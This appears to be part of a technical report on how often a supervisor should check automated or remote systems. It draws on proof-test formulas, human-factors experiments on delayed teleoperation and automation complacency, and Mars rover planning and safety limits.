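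A supervisor can also estimate the missing answers. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count each unverified case according to the probabilities the model assigned to it. On some real datasets, this recovered the share of true cases that the model had caught, but only partly corrected other measures, such as the share of its positive predictions that were right. The method relies on the model's confidence matching its actual success rate. Solozobov notes that they stop matching when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when the supervisor most needs a reliable estimate. He recommends checking real outcomes periodically. A fraud team could do this by immediately investigating a small random sample of payments, which shortens the hidden period for that sample.

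Sometimes the correct answer never becomes known. Prati and de Faria give the example of a lender who learns whether accepted applicants repay but never learns whether rejected applicants would have. If the model wrongly rejects good applicants, the lender will never discover the error from repayment records.

### Errors outside the check

Engineers who design industrial safety systems have a standard calculation for faults that can go unnoticed. A shutdown valve on a pipeline may stand open for years and then have to close in an emergency. If it jams in the meantime, there is no visible sign. Operators therefore run periodic proof tests, and IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, requires them to estimate how likely the system is to fail when needed.

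A full test is often impractical. According to *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009), it may be expensive, stop production or destroy the device, and a realistic test of a fire or toxic-gas detector may create more danger than it prevents. Operators instead move a valve perhaps 15 or 20 percent of the way, which shows whether it is stuck but not whether it would close completely. The standard's simpler assumption is that proof tests reveal every hidden fault, which *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls overly optimistic for many applications.

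Faults within the test's coverage, C, last T/2 on average. The others last until an overhaul or the end of the system's life, L, which means L/2 on average. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add the two contributions, ignoring repair time:

average probability of an undetected fault ≈ CrT/2 + (1 − C)rL/2

The table shows how improvements would change the result for a system with one fault per 1,000 hours, a test every 10 hours, a life of 1,000 hours and 90 percent coverage.

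| Arrangement | From faults the test can reveal | From other faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.0045 | 0.0500 | 0.0545 |
| Test every 5 hours | 0.0023 | 0.0500 | 0.0523 |
| Raise coverage to 95 percent | 0.0048 | 0.0250 | 0.0298 |
| Add an overhaul after 500 hours | 0.0045 | 0.0250 | 0.0295 |

Testing twice as often lowers the total by 4 percent, while halving the blind spot or the time it lasts lowers it by about 45 percent. The formula slightly overstates the risk because it counts further failures in systems that have already failed. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, accept approximations of this kind only while the failure rate times the relevant period stays below 0.1. In the example, that product is exactly 0.1 for the untested faults, and the formula gives 0.05 for their term when the exact value is 0.048.

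Brissaud and Oliveira's own figures are closer to those of real equipment. In their simplest case, hidden faults occur at a rate of 1.35 per million hours, and a proof test every six months can reveal 90 percent of them. Over eight years, the faults the test can reveal contribute 0.0027 to the average probability of failure, and the other 10 percent contribute 0.0047. Four calculation methods gave totals that agreed to within 1 percent.

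For a supervisor who pays for each check, low coverage has an odd effect on the best interval. Only a share C of the errors can benefit from her checks, so with perfect detection of those errors the interval becomes

T = √(2c/(Crk))

With 25 percent coverage, the interval in the running example rises from 3.16 to 6.32 hours. A supervisor who finds a quarter of the errors at her first check should therefore check every 1.20 hours if she missed the rest by chance. If her check cannot reveal the rest, she should check every 6.32 hours, because more frequent checks would mostly be wasted effort.

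The longer interval does not make the arrangement acceptable. Errors that the check misses can easily cost more than everything else combined. Suppose the check in the running example covers 99 percent of errors and the rest last an average of 500 hours. The missed errors then cost 0.5 per hour of work, more than the 0.383 that checking, waiting and the response lag cost together when the check covered every error.

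Combining a usual check with an occasional full audit can cost less than using either alone. Suppose the usual check costs 0.5 and covers 90 percent of errors, and a full audit costs 20 and covers all of them. The square-root rule, applied separately to each group of errors, gives a usual check every 3.33 hours and an audit every 63 hours. Leaving out the response lag, this combination costs 0.93 per hour of work, compared with 2.00 for audits alone and 5.30 for the usual check alone over a life of 1,000 hours. Operators of shutdown valves use a similar combination when they move the valve part of the way between full tests. Rausand and Lundteigen note that they may do so to make the plant safer, or to keep the same level of safety with fewer shutdowns.

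These calculations require a value for C, which is hard to obtain. Rausand and Lundteigen describe how engineers estimate it for a valve. The engineers list the ways the valve can fail, take the frequency of each from historical data, and judge how likely the test is to detect it. For this last step, they consider whether the test could reveal the fault at all (coverage, in this report's terms) and whether its result is trustworthy (detection probability).

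A new learned system has no such list of failures. Its supervisor can plant errors and count how many her check reveals, but she can plant only the kinds she has thought of. For example, if she asks a language model to revise one paragraph and plants errors only there, she won't learn that her check misses damage elsewhere in the document. Her measured coverage is therefore probably too high. A full audit of a random sample of work gives a better estimate because it counts the errors that actually occurred.

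### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should reduce a supervisor's belief that something is wrong, but the size of the reduction depends on what her check would have caught. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the work contains an error, and her check catches a share q of errors without raising false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an error after a clean report:

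0.1(1 − q)/(0.1(1 − q) + 0.9)

When a check finds no error, the probability that one is present falls from 10 percent to 1.1 percent if the check catches 90 percent of errors, but only to 8.2 percent if it catches 20 percent.

A supervisor can make up for a weak check by repeating it only if it misses errors by chance. Ten clean results from independent checks that each catch 20 percent of errors leave a 1.2 percent probability of an error, about as good as one clean result from the strong check. If the check misses errors because it covers only 20 percent of them, the probability is 8.2 percent after the first clean result and stays there however many more follow. A long record of clean reports can therefore make a supervisor much more confident than the evidence warrants.

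The same problem affects failure rates estimated from experience. After 1,000 hours without a detected failure, a supervisor with perfect checks can conclude that the rate is probably below 0.003 per hour. If her checks can detect only 20 percent of errors, the record supports that limit only for those errors. Even if she assumes that the errors her checks miss make up no more than 80 percent of all errors, her limit for the total rate is five times as high, or 0.015 per hour.

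A clean report also goes out of date. It describes the system at the moment of the check, or earlier if errors have a hidden period. If it takes a month to learn whether a fraud model's decisions were right, the model may get a perfect score today for decisions it made a month ago. New errors also keep occurring after any check. At the running example's rate of one error per 50 hours, the 1.1 percent chance of an error that remains after a strong check rises to 10 percent in less than five hours of work.

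That calculation assumes the failure rate stays the same. If engineers replace the model behind a system or give it a different kind of task, the earlier clean reports provide no evidence about errors the change introduces, and the old estimates of r, p and C may no longer apply. Changes in the system's surroundings can have the same effect. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, an unchanged prediction model became less accurate because people had changed their behaviour.

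## Experiments with people working through delays and choosing when to look

The calculations so far describe what a supervisor should do. Since the early 1960s, experimenters have observed what people actually do, first when operating mechanical hands whose movements they saw only after a delay, and later when working with dials, automated gauges and groups of robots.

### Moving and waiting

Some engineers had expected a transmission delay to make remote manipulation impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much a delay lengthened a simple manipulation task. They found that in certain circumstances they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

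Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to more complex tasks. Most of his operators adopted a move-and-wait strategy without prompting. They made one movement, stopped, and waited for the picture to catch up before making the next. Each movement is "open loop", meaning the operator makes it without seeing its effect. The strategy works because the delayed picture becomes accurate once the arm has been still for the length of the delay. An operator who keeps moving falls into the oscillation described earlier.

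Ferrell's manipulator could only grasp and move in two directions. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test at MIT with an arm that could move and turn in all six of the ways a human hand can. To create the delay, he threaded one video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape. The tape ran at 7.5 inches per second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late.

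Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version. In the easy version of the peg task, a half-inch peg went into a one-inch hole, and in the hard version the hole was an eighth of an inch wider than the peg. Each student practised for four and a half hours and then did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for 360 trials in all.

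None of the students knew the earlier research or received any advice on technique, but all of them moved and then waited. At first they overshot in every direction, but they did so less with practice. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay. Most of the extra time went into final positioning, which took many small moves with a wait after each, while carrying an object across the table took only a few large ones.

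With the delay, the students also took significantly longer to fit the plate over the peg when the hole was tight than when it was loose, but without it they took about the same time for both. A likely reason is that the television picture gave them little sense of depth. Without a delay, they made up for this by moving an object rapidly back and forth around its target until it looked right, which they could not do with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

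Waiting also caused difficulties. The students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could shift it, so Black recommended a brake. They also sometimes pressed the jaws into the table so hard that the arm could move only upwards. The picture did not show how hard they were pressing, so their checks only partly covered this error, and some students went through several cycles of moving and waiting before they corrected it.

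These results come from three people doing tasks that took a few seconds without a delay. Black stopped and repeated any trial in which a student made a mistake that changed the task, such as knocking the objects out of place. His times therefore cover successful work through a delay but exclude the time needed to recover from a serious error.

### Predicting the completion time

Move-and-wait makes the effect of a delay easy to calculate. Let t₀ be the time the task takes without a delay, N the number of waits, t_r the operator's reaction time and D the round-trip delay. Each wait lasts for the delay plus the moment the operator needs to react to the new picture, so

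completion time = t₀ + N(t_r + D)

The quantity in brackets is the response lag, d, with the decision shortened to a reaction. Suppose an operator needs 6 seconds to put a peg in a hole without a delay and 14 waits with one, and reacts in 0.3 seconds. Black's delay of 3.5 seconds gives

6 + 14 × 3.8 = 59.2 seconds

or about ten times the undelayed time, as he found. The table applies the formula to longer distances.

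| Place | Round-trip delay | Time for the peg |
|---|---|---|
| Same room | none | 6 seconds |
| Moon | 2.7 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 6.1 minutes | about 85 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 44.6 minutes | about 10.4 hours |

At the distance of Mars, the undelayed time and the reaction time add little to the length of the job, so an engineer who wants to shorten it has to reduce the number of waits.

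That number depends on how precise the task is. According to Black, Ferrell found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the distance to be moved divided by the permissible final error. To see why, suppose every blind move leaves a quarter of the remaining distance. An operator who starts 160 millimetres from the target is 40 millimetres away after one move, then 10, 2.5 and 0.6. She needs three moves to come within 4 millimetres and four to come within 1 millimetre. Making the task four times as precise therefore adds one move and one wait, however far away she started.

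Black plotted average completion time against the average number of waits for his own three tasks and their parts, and the points lay close to a straight line. Completion times varied more from trial to trial with the delay than without it, even relative to their average, probably because the number of waits varied.

The formula also predicts that time rises linearly with the delay if the number of waits stays the same. McCandlish tested delays of up to 12.8 seconds in his block-moving simulation and was one of the three operators. The table gives the average of ten successful runs.

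| Delay | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | McCandlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 s | 91 s | 72 s |
| 3.2 s | 119 s | 127 s | 120 s |
| 8.0 s | 174 s | 198 s | 167 s |
| 12.8 s | 260 s | 230 s | 287 s |

Over the whole range, each second of delay added 11 to 17 seconds to the completion time, as if the operators had waited that many times. The increase was only roughly linear. For Operator 1 and McCandlish, raising the delay from 8 to 12.8 seconds added more time than raising it from 0 to 8 seconds. These two also gave more commands as the delay grew. Operator 1 averaged 20 commands without a delay and 32 at 12.8 seconds, while Operator 2 went only from 22 to 24. McCandlish suspected that irritation made the work worse. A completion time predicted from the number of moves made without a delay may therefore be too low when the delay is long.

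The formula does not apply at short delays because people don't wait. Two of McCandlish's operators could not detect a delay of 0.27 seconds and did not believe there was one.

### Handing the precise movements to the machine

A computer beside the distant arm can reduce the number of waits, because it reads its own touch sensors without delay. McCandlish tested this by having two operators do the task with and without his three automatic routines for lifting the block, finding the hole and letting go.

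| Delay and method | Operator 1, time | Operator 1, commands | Operator 2, time | Operator 2, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, by hand | 90 s | 20.0 | 91 s | 22.0 |
| None, all routines | 140 s | 18.7 | 129 s | 17.1 |
| 12.8 s, by hand | 210 s | 30.3 | 230 s | 24.2 |
| 12.8 s, all routines | 207 s | 20.5 | 286 s | 16.4 |

With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both operators but did not clearly save time. Operator 1 was as fast by hand, though an earlier set of his manual runs had averaged 260 seconds, and Operator 2 was slower with the routines. Without a delay, the routines made the job take about 50% longer, which irritated both men. Both still found the routines very useful at a delay of 12.8 seconds and appeared less strained. Operator 1 objected when he had to go back to working by hand.

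The formula for move-and-wait helps explain the times. The routines were slow, partly because they stopped all motion before each new step. Without a delay, they added 38 seconds for one operator and 49 for the other. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, each wait takes about 13 seconds, so the routines had to eliminate three or four waits before they saved any time, and McCandlish saw that the operators still waited. At the shortest distance to Mars, each wait would take six minutes, so eliminating just one would save about seven times the 49 seconds that the routines added.

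McCandlish's instructions also weaken the comparison of times, because he told the operators to use as few commands as they could and not to try to finish as quickly as possible. The drop in commands is therefore the firmer result, and it measures how often a person had to intervene. For this task, direct control was better when there was no delay, and supervision made the work easier when the delay was long and the movements were precise. The experiment had only two operators and one task, so it cannot show where the boundary between these cases lies in general.

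Operators still had to use judgment with the routines. They had to bring the fingers to roughly the right place and decide when to start each routine, although in early trials they assumed they only had to press switches. The number of failed attempts did not fall measurably. While a routine ran, the operators liked to see a picture now and then to check that it was doing what they had intended.

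### Working from occasional pictures

McCandlish also tested operators who saw only occasional pictures. In some runs, the screen showed the task for 0.6 seconds about every four seconds and was dark in between. The three operators took between 18 and 44 percent longer than with a continuous picture, depending on the delay and on how sluggishly the block moved. They needed at most a quarter more commands, and usually the increase was much smaller.

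In a further test, he replaced each brief moving view with a still picture, which hid the block's speed. One newcomer took 176 seconds with still pictures and 140 with moving ones, but he did all the runs with still pictures first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Two other operators had nearly the same average times with both. McCandlish concluded that a low-capacity link, or one link shared between several operators, might be enough for remote manipulation. His results support this where slower work is acceptable, and suggest that a supervisor could divide her attention between machines.

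### How often people look at a moving dial

In McCandlish's tests, the computer scheduled the views, whereas pilots and plant operators choose when to look at each of many instruments. Senders proposed that how often they look at an instrument should depend on how fast its reading changes.

His rule comes from signal theory. Here, a signal's bandwidth, w, is the highest frequency it contains. Reconstructing the whole signal from separate readings requires at least 2w readings per second. If a needle's fastest swing takes ten seconds from one peak to the next, its bandwidth is 0.1 cycles per second, and the observer must look at least every five seconds. Someone who looked only every ten seconds might see the needle at the same height each time and think it was still.

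Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, combined this rule with an estimate of how long each look takes. Let A be the typical size of the needle's swings and E the reading error that the observer can accept. Each look must then yield log₂(A/E) bits of information. If every bit takes K seconds to absorb and moving the eyes adds a fixed time C, an instrument takes up a share of the observer's time equal to

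2w(K log₂(A/E) + C)

The observer's workload is the sum of the shares of all the instruments. Suppose the swings are 16 times the acceptable error, reading each bit takes 0.1 seconds, and moving the eyes takes 0.2 seconds. One look then lasts 0.6 seconds.

| Fastest swing of the dial | Look every | Share of the observer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 6 percent |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 12 percent |
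| 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 24 percent |
| 2.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds | 48 percent |

Checking these four dials takes 90 percent of her time. A fifth dial with a ten-second swing would bring the total to 102 percent, and she could no longer keep up. If she could accept errors four times as large, each look would take 0.4 seconds, and the original four dials would take 60 percent of her time.

Even below 100 percent, an observer may miss something, because a second dial may need her attention while she is reading the first. Senders and his colleagues therefore treated the instruments as customers waiting for one clerk, with a queue that grows longer as the clerk gets busier.

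To test the rule, Senders and his colleagues gave people four voltmeters whose needles wandered at random at different speeds. The observers had to press a button whenever a needle passed a set limit, while the experimenters recorded their eye movements. Moray (1980) reports in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* that beginners used all sorts of patterns, such as going round the dials clockwise. After several hours, they looked at each dial about as often as the rule predicted, and became less aware of what their eyes were doing. Senders also found that pilots' eye movements agreed well with the rule and less well with the pilots' own accounts of where they looked. A supervisor's description of her checking habits may be equally unreliable.

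The agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than it first appears. The rule is meant for reconstructing everything a needle did, but people watching for a limit only need to know whether the needle has crossed it. Senders and colleagues themselves raised this problem about an earlier study with the same kind of task. All the needles in that study had the same average swing and the same limit, so faster needles crossed it proportionally more often, and anyone watching for crossings would have had to divide their looks in proportion to bandwidth. With unequal swings or limits, the proportions would have been different.

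They suggested that an observer watching for a limit should instead look again once the chance that the needle has crossed it exceeds some threshold, which depends on the effort of looking and the consequences of missing a crossing. The time to the next look then depends on the last reading, and is shorter if the needle was close to its limit than if it was in the middle of its range. This principle is closer to the calculations in the earlier sections, but it uses more of what the supervisor saw. Most of this more elaborate theory was still untested when they published it.

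Moray also reports two findings that did not fit the simple rule. Hamilton used a similar task but did not get the same result, and suggested that people follow the rule only when working near the limit of their capacity, and otherwise use conscious strategies of their own, which are less efficient. In a study by Moray, Synnock and Richards, observers could control how fast the information arrived, and they settled on looking at fixed intervals.

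A display that is slow to read can upset any such schedule. Moray and Richards recorded radar operators' eye movements once a second. An operator looking at the "tote", a crowded board that was hard to read, had a 69 percent chance of still looking at it one second later. For a fighter aircraft on the screen, the chance was 40 percent. At those rates, the average look lasts about 3.2 seconds for the board and 1.7 for the fighter, and everything else on the screen goes unwatched in the meantime. For a supervisor with several machines, a clearer report from one therefore shortens that check and prevents delays in checking the others.

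### When each look has a price

People who choose when to look may still choose badly when looking is penalized. Sheridan and Rouse tested this with a signal that varied at random but changed smoothly enough for people to predict it some way ahead. Without time pressure, subjects decided when to take a reading and what setting to use until the next one. Each subject's score combined a penalty for the readings with the average squared difference between setting and signal, so taking readings too often or too rarely made the score worse.

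The subjects departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways, including the avoidance of long intervals mentioned earlier. To measure these departures, Sheridan and Rouse found the conditions under which each person's behaviour would have been closest to optimal, and compared them with the real conditions.

Suppose a supervisor checks twice as often as is optimal under the square-root rule. Her schedule would be right if each check caused a quarter of the loss it actually does, or if the machine made errors four times as often. She may also know both figures and still dislike leaving the machine alone. We can't tell from her behaviour alone which explanation is correct. Her habit raises the combined loss from checking and waiting by 25 percent, so a moderate dislike of long intervals doesn't do much harm.

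Moray points out that a supervisor who follows an optimum like the one Sheridan published in 1970 has to estimate the interval and notice when it has run out, which adds a second task to supervising. An alarm clock can do part of that work. Moray's review adds that people generally demand too much information before deciding and don't make the best use of what they have, although with enough practice they come surprisingly close to the optimum.

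### Missed failures when automation seems steady

People who supervise automation that usually works may look too seldom, unlike Sheridan and Rouse's subjects, who looked too often. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested this with 40 people and a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, each person steered with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person was supposed to notice and correct. Each person did four 30-minute sessions.

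For some participants, the automatic system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with the constant system noticed only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing system noticed about four in five. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Other participants, who only had to watch the gauges, caught nearly all the malfunctions the system missed, whichever system they had.

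Parasuraman and his colleagues called the effect complacency. The last result shows that people could see the malfunctions when they looked, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. A supervisor's chance of detecting a malfunction therefore depends on her other duties as well as on the quality of a check. An organization that tests its staff with planted errors while they have nothing else to do will probably overestimate their detection rate.

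It is less clear whether the people who missed malfunctions were behaving badly. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that even a person who divides her attention in the best possible way will miss some signals. Suppose a gauge shows a malfunction for ten seconds and a supervisor with other urgent work should look at it every 30 seconds. She will catch only a third of the malfunctions even though she is following the best schedule. To establish complacency, an experimenter has to compare how often a person looks with how often she should, not just count missed signals. The objection is a good one, but it does not explain the difference between the groups, who had the same other work. People with the changing system were evidently able to notice more failures. Their steering or fuel management may have been worse as a result, in which case who did better depends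 on the value of those tasks.

Failures were far more frequent in the experiment than in most real work. Each participant could expect the automation to miss several malfunctions within ten minutes, whereas the operator of a well-run plant may go months without a serious one. Real supervisors might therefore be less watchful than the participants, though they are also better trained and have much more at stake. Moray quotes a similar comparison by Rasmussen, who observed that laboratory subjects have precise instructions, little training and small rewards, while industrial operators must often work out for themselves what their goals require.

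The errors were also visible to anyone who looked at the right gauge, and the same is true of Senders' needles. These experiments therefore show how people divide their looks among signals they know how to read, but not how long a person would take to find an error that leaves every gauge normal.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor who can leave one machine alone for a while can use that time to serve another. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed several measures for this situation. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in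 Multitasking Environments*, developed the connection between these quantities. For identical robots,

fan-out = neglect time/interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can serve four others while it works, so she can operate five robots in total.

Neglect time resembles a check interval, but experimenters measure it instead of calculating it from costs. They leave a robot alone and record how its performance declines, whether because it makes an error, gets stuck or reaches the end of its instructions. The result depends on the level of performance the experimenters consider acceptable and on the surroundings, since a robot in a cluttered building needs help sooner than one in an open field.

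The formula gives an upper limit on the number of robots one operator can handle. An operator with five such robots is busy every minute, so if two need her at once, one has to wait, just as one of Senders' dials may have to wait while the observer reads another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the calculation, along with the time an operator loses when she has not noticed that a vehicle needs her or has forgotten what it was doing. Both reduce the number of vehicles she can handle.

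A communication delay can reduce fan-out by lengthening each interaction. Suppose the same robots are on Mars when it is nearest Earth, and the operator has to wait for an answer five times during each interaction. The waits add about 30 minutes. If she does nothing else while she waits, each interaction takes 32 minutes, while a robot still works alone for only 8. The formula then gives a fan-out of 1.25, so she can operate just one robot.

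If she attends to other robots during the waits, each robot still needs only 2 minutes of her time in a cycle that now lasts 40 minutes, so she could serve 20 robots instead of 5. But each would work for only 8 minutes in every 40. Together they would do as much work as four robots running continuously, which is the same as her five robots did without the delay, when each worked 8 minutes in every 10. In this arrangement, delay does not reduce the total work one supervisor can direct, provided that she has enough robots and loses nothing when she switches between them, but it does increase the number of robots needed.

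The second condition is hard to meet. An operator who returns to a robot after half an hour has to remember what she asked it to do and work out what has happened since. According to Moray, people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, but no more than about three when they must keep adding new items and dropping old ones. If every return took the operator of the 20 robots one extra minute, one interaction with its five interruptions would take 7 minutes of her attention instead of 2, and she could keep the equivalent of only about one robot working instead of four. A robot that can carry out its whole task from a single set of instructions avoids both the waits and the interruptions.

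## How spacecraft are commanded, left alone and checked

Spacecraft controllers usually send enough commands for a day or more of work. The spacecraft carries them out alone, and the controllers see the results at the next scheduled contact. Controllers have worked this way for decades, and their papers describe what determines the time between contacts and what protects the spacecraft in the meantime.

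### One planning cycle on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates two rovers on Mars, Curiosity and Perseverance. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical sol, or Martian day, of Curiosity's mission. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth.

In the morning, the rover receives its commands and starts work. Three to five times during the sol, an orbiter passes overhead, collects the rover's data and forwards them to Earth. Data from the later passes may arrive too late for the next planning shift, so the team arranges each sol around the last pass whose data arrive in time, which it calls the decisional pass. A drive must end early enough for the rover to photograph its new surroundings before this pass. The rover must then stay where it is, because the pictures would be of little use for planning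 if it moved again.

The team on Earth first assesses the rover's condition and the results of the previous plan. A weekly outline sets the main aims for the sol and how much energy, time and data the team can use. Scientists then choose targets, and engineers write, review and send the commands.

Perseverance follows a similar cycle. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the rover's drivers sketch a route on a terrain model built from rover and orbital pictures, simulate the drive, and check the resulting commands. In the team that collects rock samples, each operator usually helps plan an activity on the first day, writes its commands on the second, and examines the result on the third. If the activity fails, someone who helped plan it is there to help find out why.

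Verma and her colleagues write that, because of the communication delay, there is usually at most one opportunity per sol to send commands. Signal travel time explains little of this limit. Suppose a rover receives its commands at 9:00 by the local Mars clock and stops at 11:00 with a wheel jammed against a rock. The decisional pass is at 16:00, and new commands arrive at 9:00 the next morning. The exposure time is 22 hours, including a response lag of 17 hours. Signal travel takes up 6 to 45 minutes of that lag, depending on the position of Mars, but the new commands would still arrive at 9:00 if it were instantaneous.

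People need much of the remaining time. Verma and colleagues report that the sampling team takes two to three hours to assess the previous sol. Kivrak, a student who took notes at Perseverance's planning meetings, describes a planning day of about six hours. For the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* gives a turnaround of 18 hours or less.

### When the planners fall behind

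Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, the rover's afternoon report reaches Earth about 40 minutes later each day. According to Spaceflight101's *MSL Science Planning & Operations*, the Curiosity team starts its shift later each day to match, moving from 6 am to 1 pm over ten or eleven days. After that, the data arrive too late for the team to finish a plan before the shift ends, so planning moves to the next shift. The rover then gets its new commands a sol later, and the response lag in the example grows from 17 hours to about 42.

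The team could avoid this by working at night. Perseverance's operators lived on Mars time at first, starting 40 minutes later every day, but had stopped by sol 67. On a normal schedule, the team has "restricted sols", when the rover must not do anything that would make the latest pictures out of date. The team also plans several sols at once to cover weekends and holidays.

Gaines and his colleagues followed three Curiosity campaigns sol by sol to see how this limited the rover's work. In the table, each planning shift counts as one check. The last column gives the sols on which the rover did little for the campaign because the team had not yet seen where its last drive had left it.

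| Campaign | Sols | Planning shifts | Restricted shifts | Sols per shift | Sols lost after a drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 | 9 | 7 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Artist's Drive | 24 | 20 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Marias Pass | 24 | 16 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

Pahrump Hills had the easiest terrain but the smallest share of fully productive sols, 32 percent compared with 37 and 42 percent for the other two campaigns. Gaines and his colleagues attribute the number of restricted shifts largely to luck, because the campaign started just before a restricted period. This makes the comparison fairer than if the team had chosen the schedule to suit the terrain. But there were only three campaigns, and Pahrump Hills also lost three sols because of a conflict with observations of a passing comet.

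A rover under this schedule stops driving while it waits for its supervisor, but it can still measure the weather or photograph its surroundings. The planners ran out of time to prepare the extra work that a machine should, in theory, receive at each check when it has to wait longer for a reply. Curiosity's computer was active 12 percent less in two-sol plans and 15 percent less in three-sol plans. Gaines and colleagues estimate that, over the three campaigns, the rover had enough spare energy and waking time for another 204 hours of campaign work, or about three hours a sol.

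The orbiters' paths also affect how often the team can plan. Some orbiters pass over a rover at about the same local time every sol, which gives the team a dependable report at the end of each working day, while others pass at changing times. Gaines and his colleagues expected more restricted sols as orbiters with changing pass times replaced the others. In *MSL relay coordination and tactical planning*, Thomas, Laubach and colleagues (2019) studied how to schedule regular passes with two of the newer orbiters, MAVEN and TGO.

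### Removing one check and keeping another

Perseverance's drill grinds a flat patch on a rock so that instruments can examine material below the weathered surface. The whole process used to take three planning cycles. In the first, the rover photographed possible targets and the team analysed them. In the second, it ground the rock, and in the third, it placed its instruments.

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team eliminated the first cycle. A new program cut most of the target analysis from hours to seconds. Without the close-up pictures, the team knew less precisely where the drill would land. They accepted 87 percent confidence in the drill's position where a miss would only waste time, but kept the usual 99.7 percent where a miss might damage the rover.

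They also kept the check between grinding and placing the instruments, because nobody can predict the shape of the ground after grinding accurately enough to skip it. Grinding leaves piles of debris and sometimes breaks or shifts the rock, and the two instruments work only 2.55 and 4.8 centimetres from the surface.

The first six abrasions under the shorter procedure all succeeded, which is encouraging but not much evidence about rare problems. If the procedure failed one time in ten, six successes in a row would still happen 53 percent of the time.

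### Limits that stop a drive

During a drive, the rover's computer makes the checks that its drivers cannot. Sensors measure the rover's tilt eight times a second, or 72,000 times in a drive of two and a half hours. The software stops the rover if the tilt exceeds a limit, which was 25 degrees in 2024, or if a wheel's motor draws too much current for too long.

Another limit is on wheel slip. The rover measures how far it has moved by comparing successive pictures of nearby ground, a method called visual odometry. If it has moved much less than its wheels have turned, it may be digging itself in, so the software ends the drive.

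The rover also estimates how far off its calculated position might be. As this uncertainty grows during a drive, the software enlarges the forbidden areas on its map. Eventually no safe path remains, and the rover stops until it can establish its position again. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover first established its position on Mars by itself in February 2026, by matching its own pictures to an orbital map. The processor that does the matching has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two runs agree to within about ten centimetres.

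These limits don't cover every hazard. Stereo cameras reveal the shape of the ground, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape alone doesn't fully predict slip. The paper trains a model on data from about 500 sols of Perseverance's operations to estimate how passable the terrain is, and tests it on a similar rover on Earth. Human drivers mark zones that the rover must avoid because of hazards it can't detect, but they also misjudged a hill called Summerland Trail. They expected it to be easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground the rovers had crossed before, but the soil gave so little grip that numerous drives ended early.

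Sometimes the drivers have to relax a limit. On one 75-metre stretch, the ground was so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and the resulting faults cut short two drives. For the third, the drivers allowed the rover to continue as long as visual odometry worked at least once every 20 metres. They chose this distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink. This limit applies the rule for harm that becomes final, with the interval measured in metres instead of hours.

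A fault can also be too small to trip any limit. In detailed data from sol 1108, engineers noticed that a steering motor had turned about 100 degrees after its brake should have been holding it. They then found similar movements in the records of six earlier drives. Tests on Earth showed that the brakes sometimes needed longer to close than the software allowed. The engineers raised the allowed time from 110 to 250 milliseconds, but the change reached Mars only on sol 1213, more than 100 sols after the drive that revealed the problem.

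### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

A stopped rover can usually wait for help, but a spacecraft in flight has to keep its solar panels facing the Sun and its antenna pointing towards Earth even when something has failed. If its software detects a serious fault that it cannot correct, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode. The software abandons the planned commands, switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment, turns the craft so that it has power and can communicate, and waits for instructions. Safe mode therefore lengthens S, the time until damage becomes final, so that a correction with a long response lag can still arrive in time. However, planned work stops until controllers have found the cause, even if the alarm was false.

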